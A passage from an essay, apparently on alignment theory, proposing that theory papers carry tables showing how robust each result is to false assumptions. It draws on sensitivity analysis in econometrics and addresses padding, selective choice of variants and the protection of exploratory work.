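
Completing a table may be too much work, since it may take new mathematics and most authors have already spent months on the original proof. They can mark a cell "unknown", and they need only their existing proof to say where it uses each assumption. Economists already have a tool for some of this work. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* offers a measure that helps readers predict how a false assumption would change an estimate, and says that it takes negligible computation even for complex models. No equally general tool exists for theorems, though an explicit bound does a similar job.

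Authors might also fill in the table by rote. Goldberg and colleagues found that made-up justifications could raise a paper's score from the checklist assistant. Reviewers can check a step in a proof, a counterexample or a bound, so cells that give one of these are hard to fake. The evidence column is easier to pad, and reviewers should not count "this assumption is standard" as evidence.

Selective choice of variants is a harder problem. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argued that Leamer's method was arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace, because somebody still has to decide which variables are doubtful. An alignment theorist could likewise test a theorem only against random slips, which many theorems survive, and skip systematic errors. Including a correct model among the variants doesn't solve this. Ericsson (2008), in *The Fragility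 of Sensitivity Analysis*, showed that doing so is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to count as robust in Leamer's sense.

Theorists could reduce the problem by starting from a standard list of idealizations, so that readers notice when a paper omits one, and by letting a critic choose some of the variants. Richard Ngo informally acted as such a critic for the power-seeking theorems.

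Finally, a strict rule could discourage exploratory work. The first theorem about a new problem may be worth publishing even if most of its rows say "untested", as they often will, because it gives others something to test. NeurIPS (2026) already allows high-risk ideas with preliminary results, and its reviewers aren't supposed to mark theory papers down for lacking experiments. It makes sense to ask for more evidence when a paper claims more. Cross and colleagues, for example, didn't claim to show what training is likely to produce, so they hardly needed the last column. A paper that tells developers a design is safe does need it, and filling it in would also force the theorist to state what each symbol refers to, which is a good defense against mathiness.
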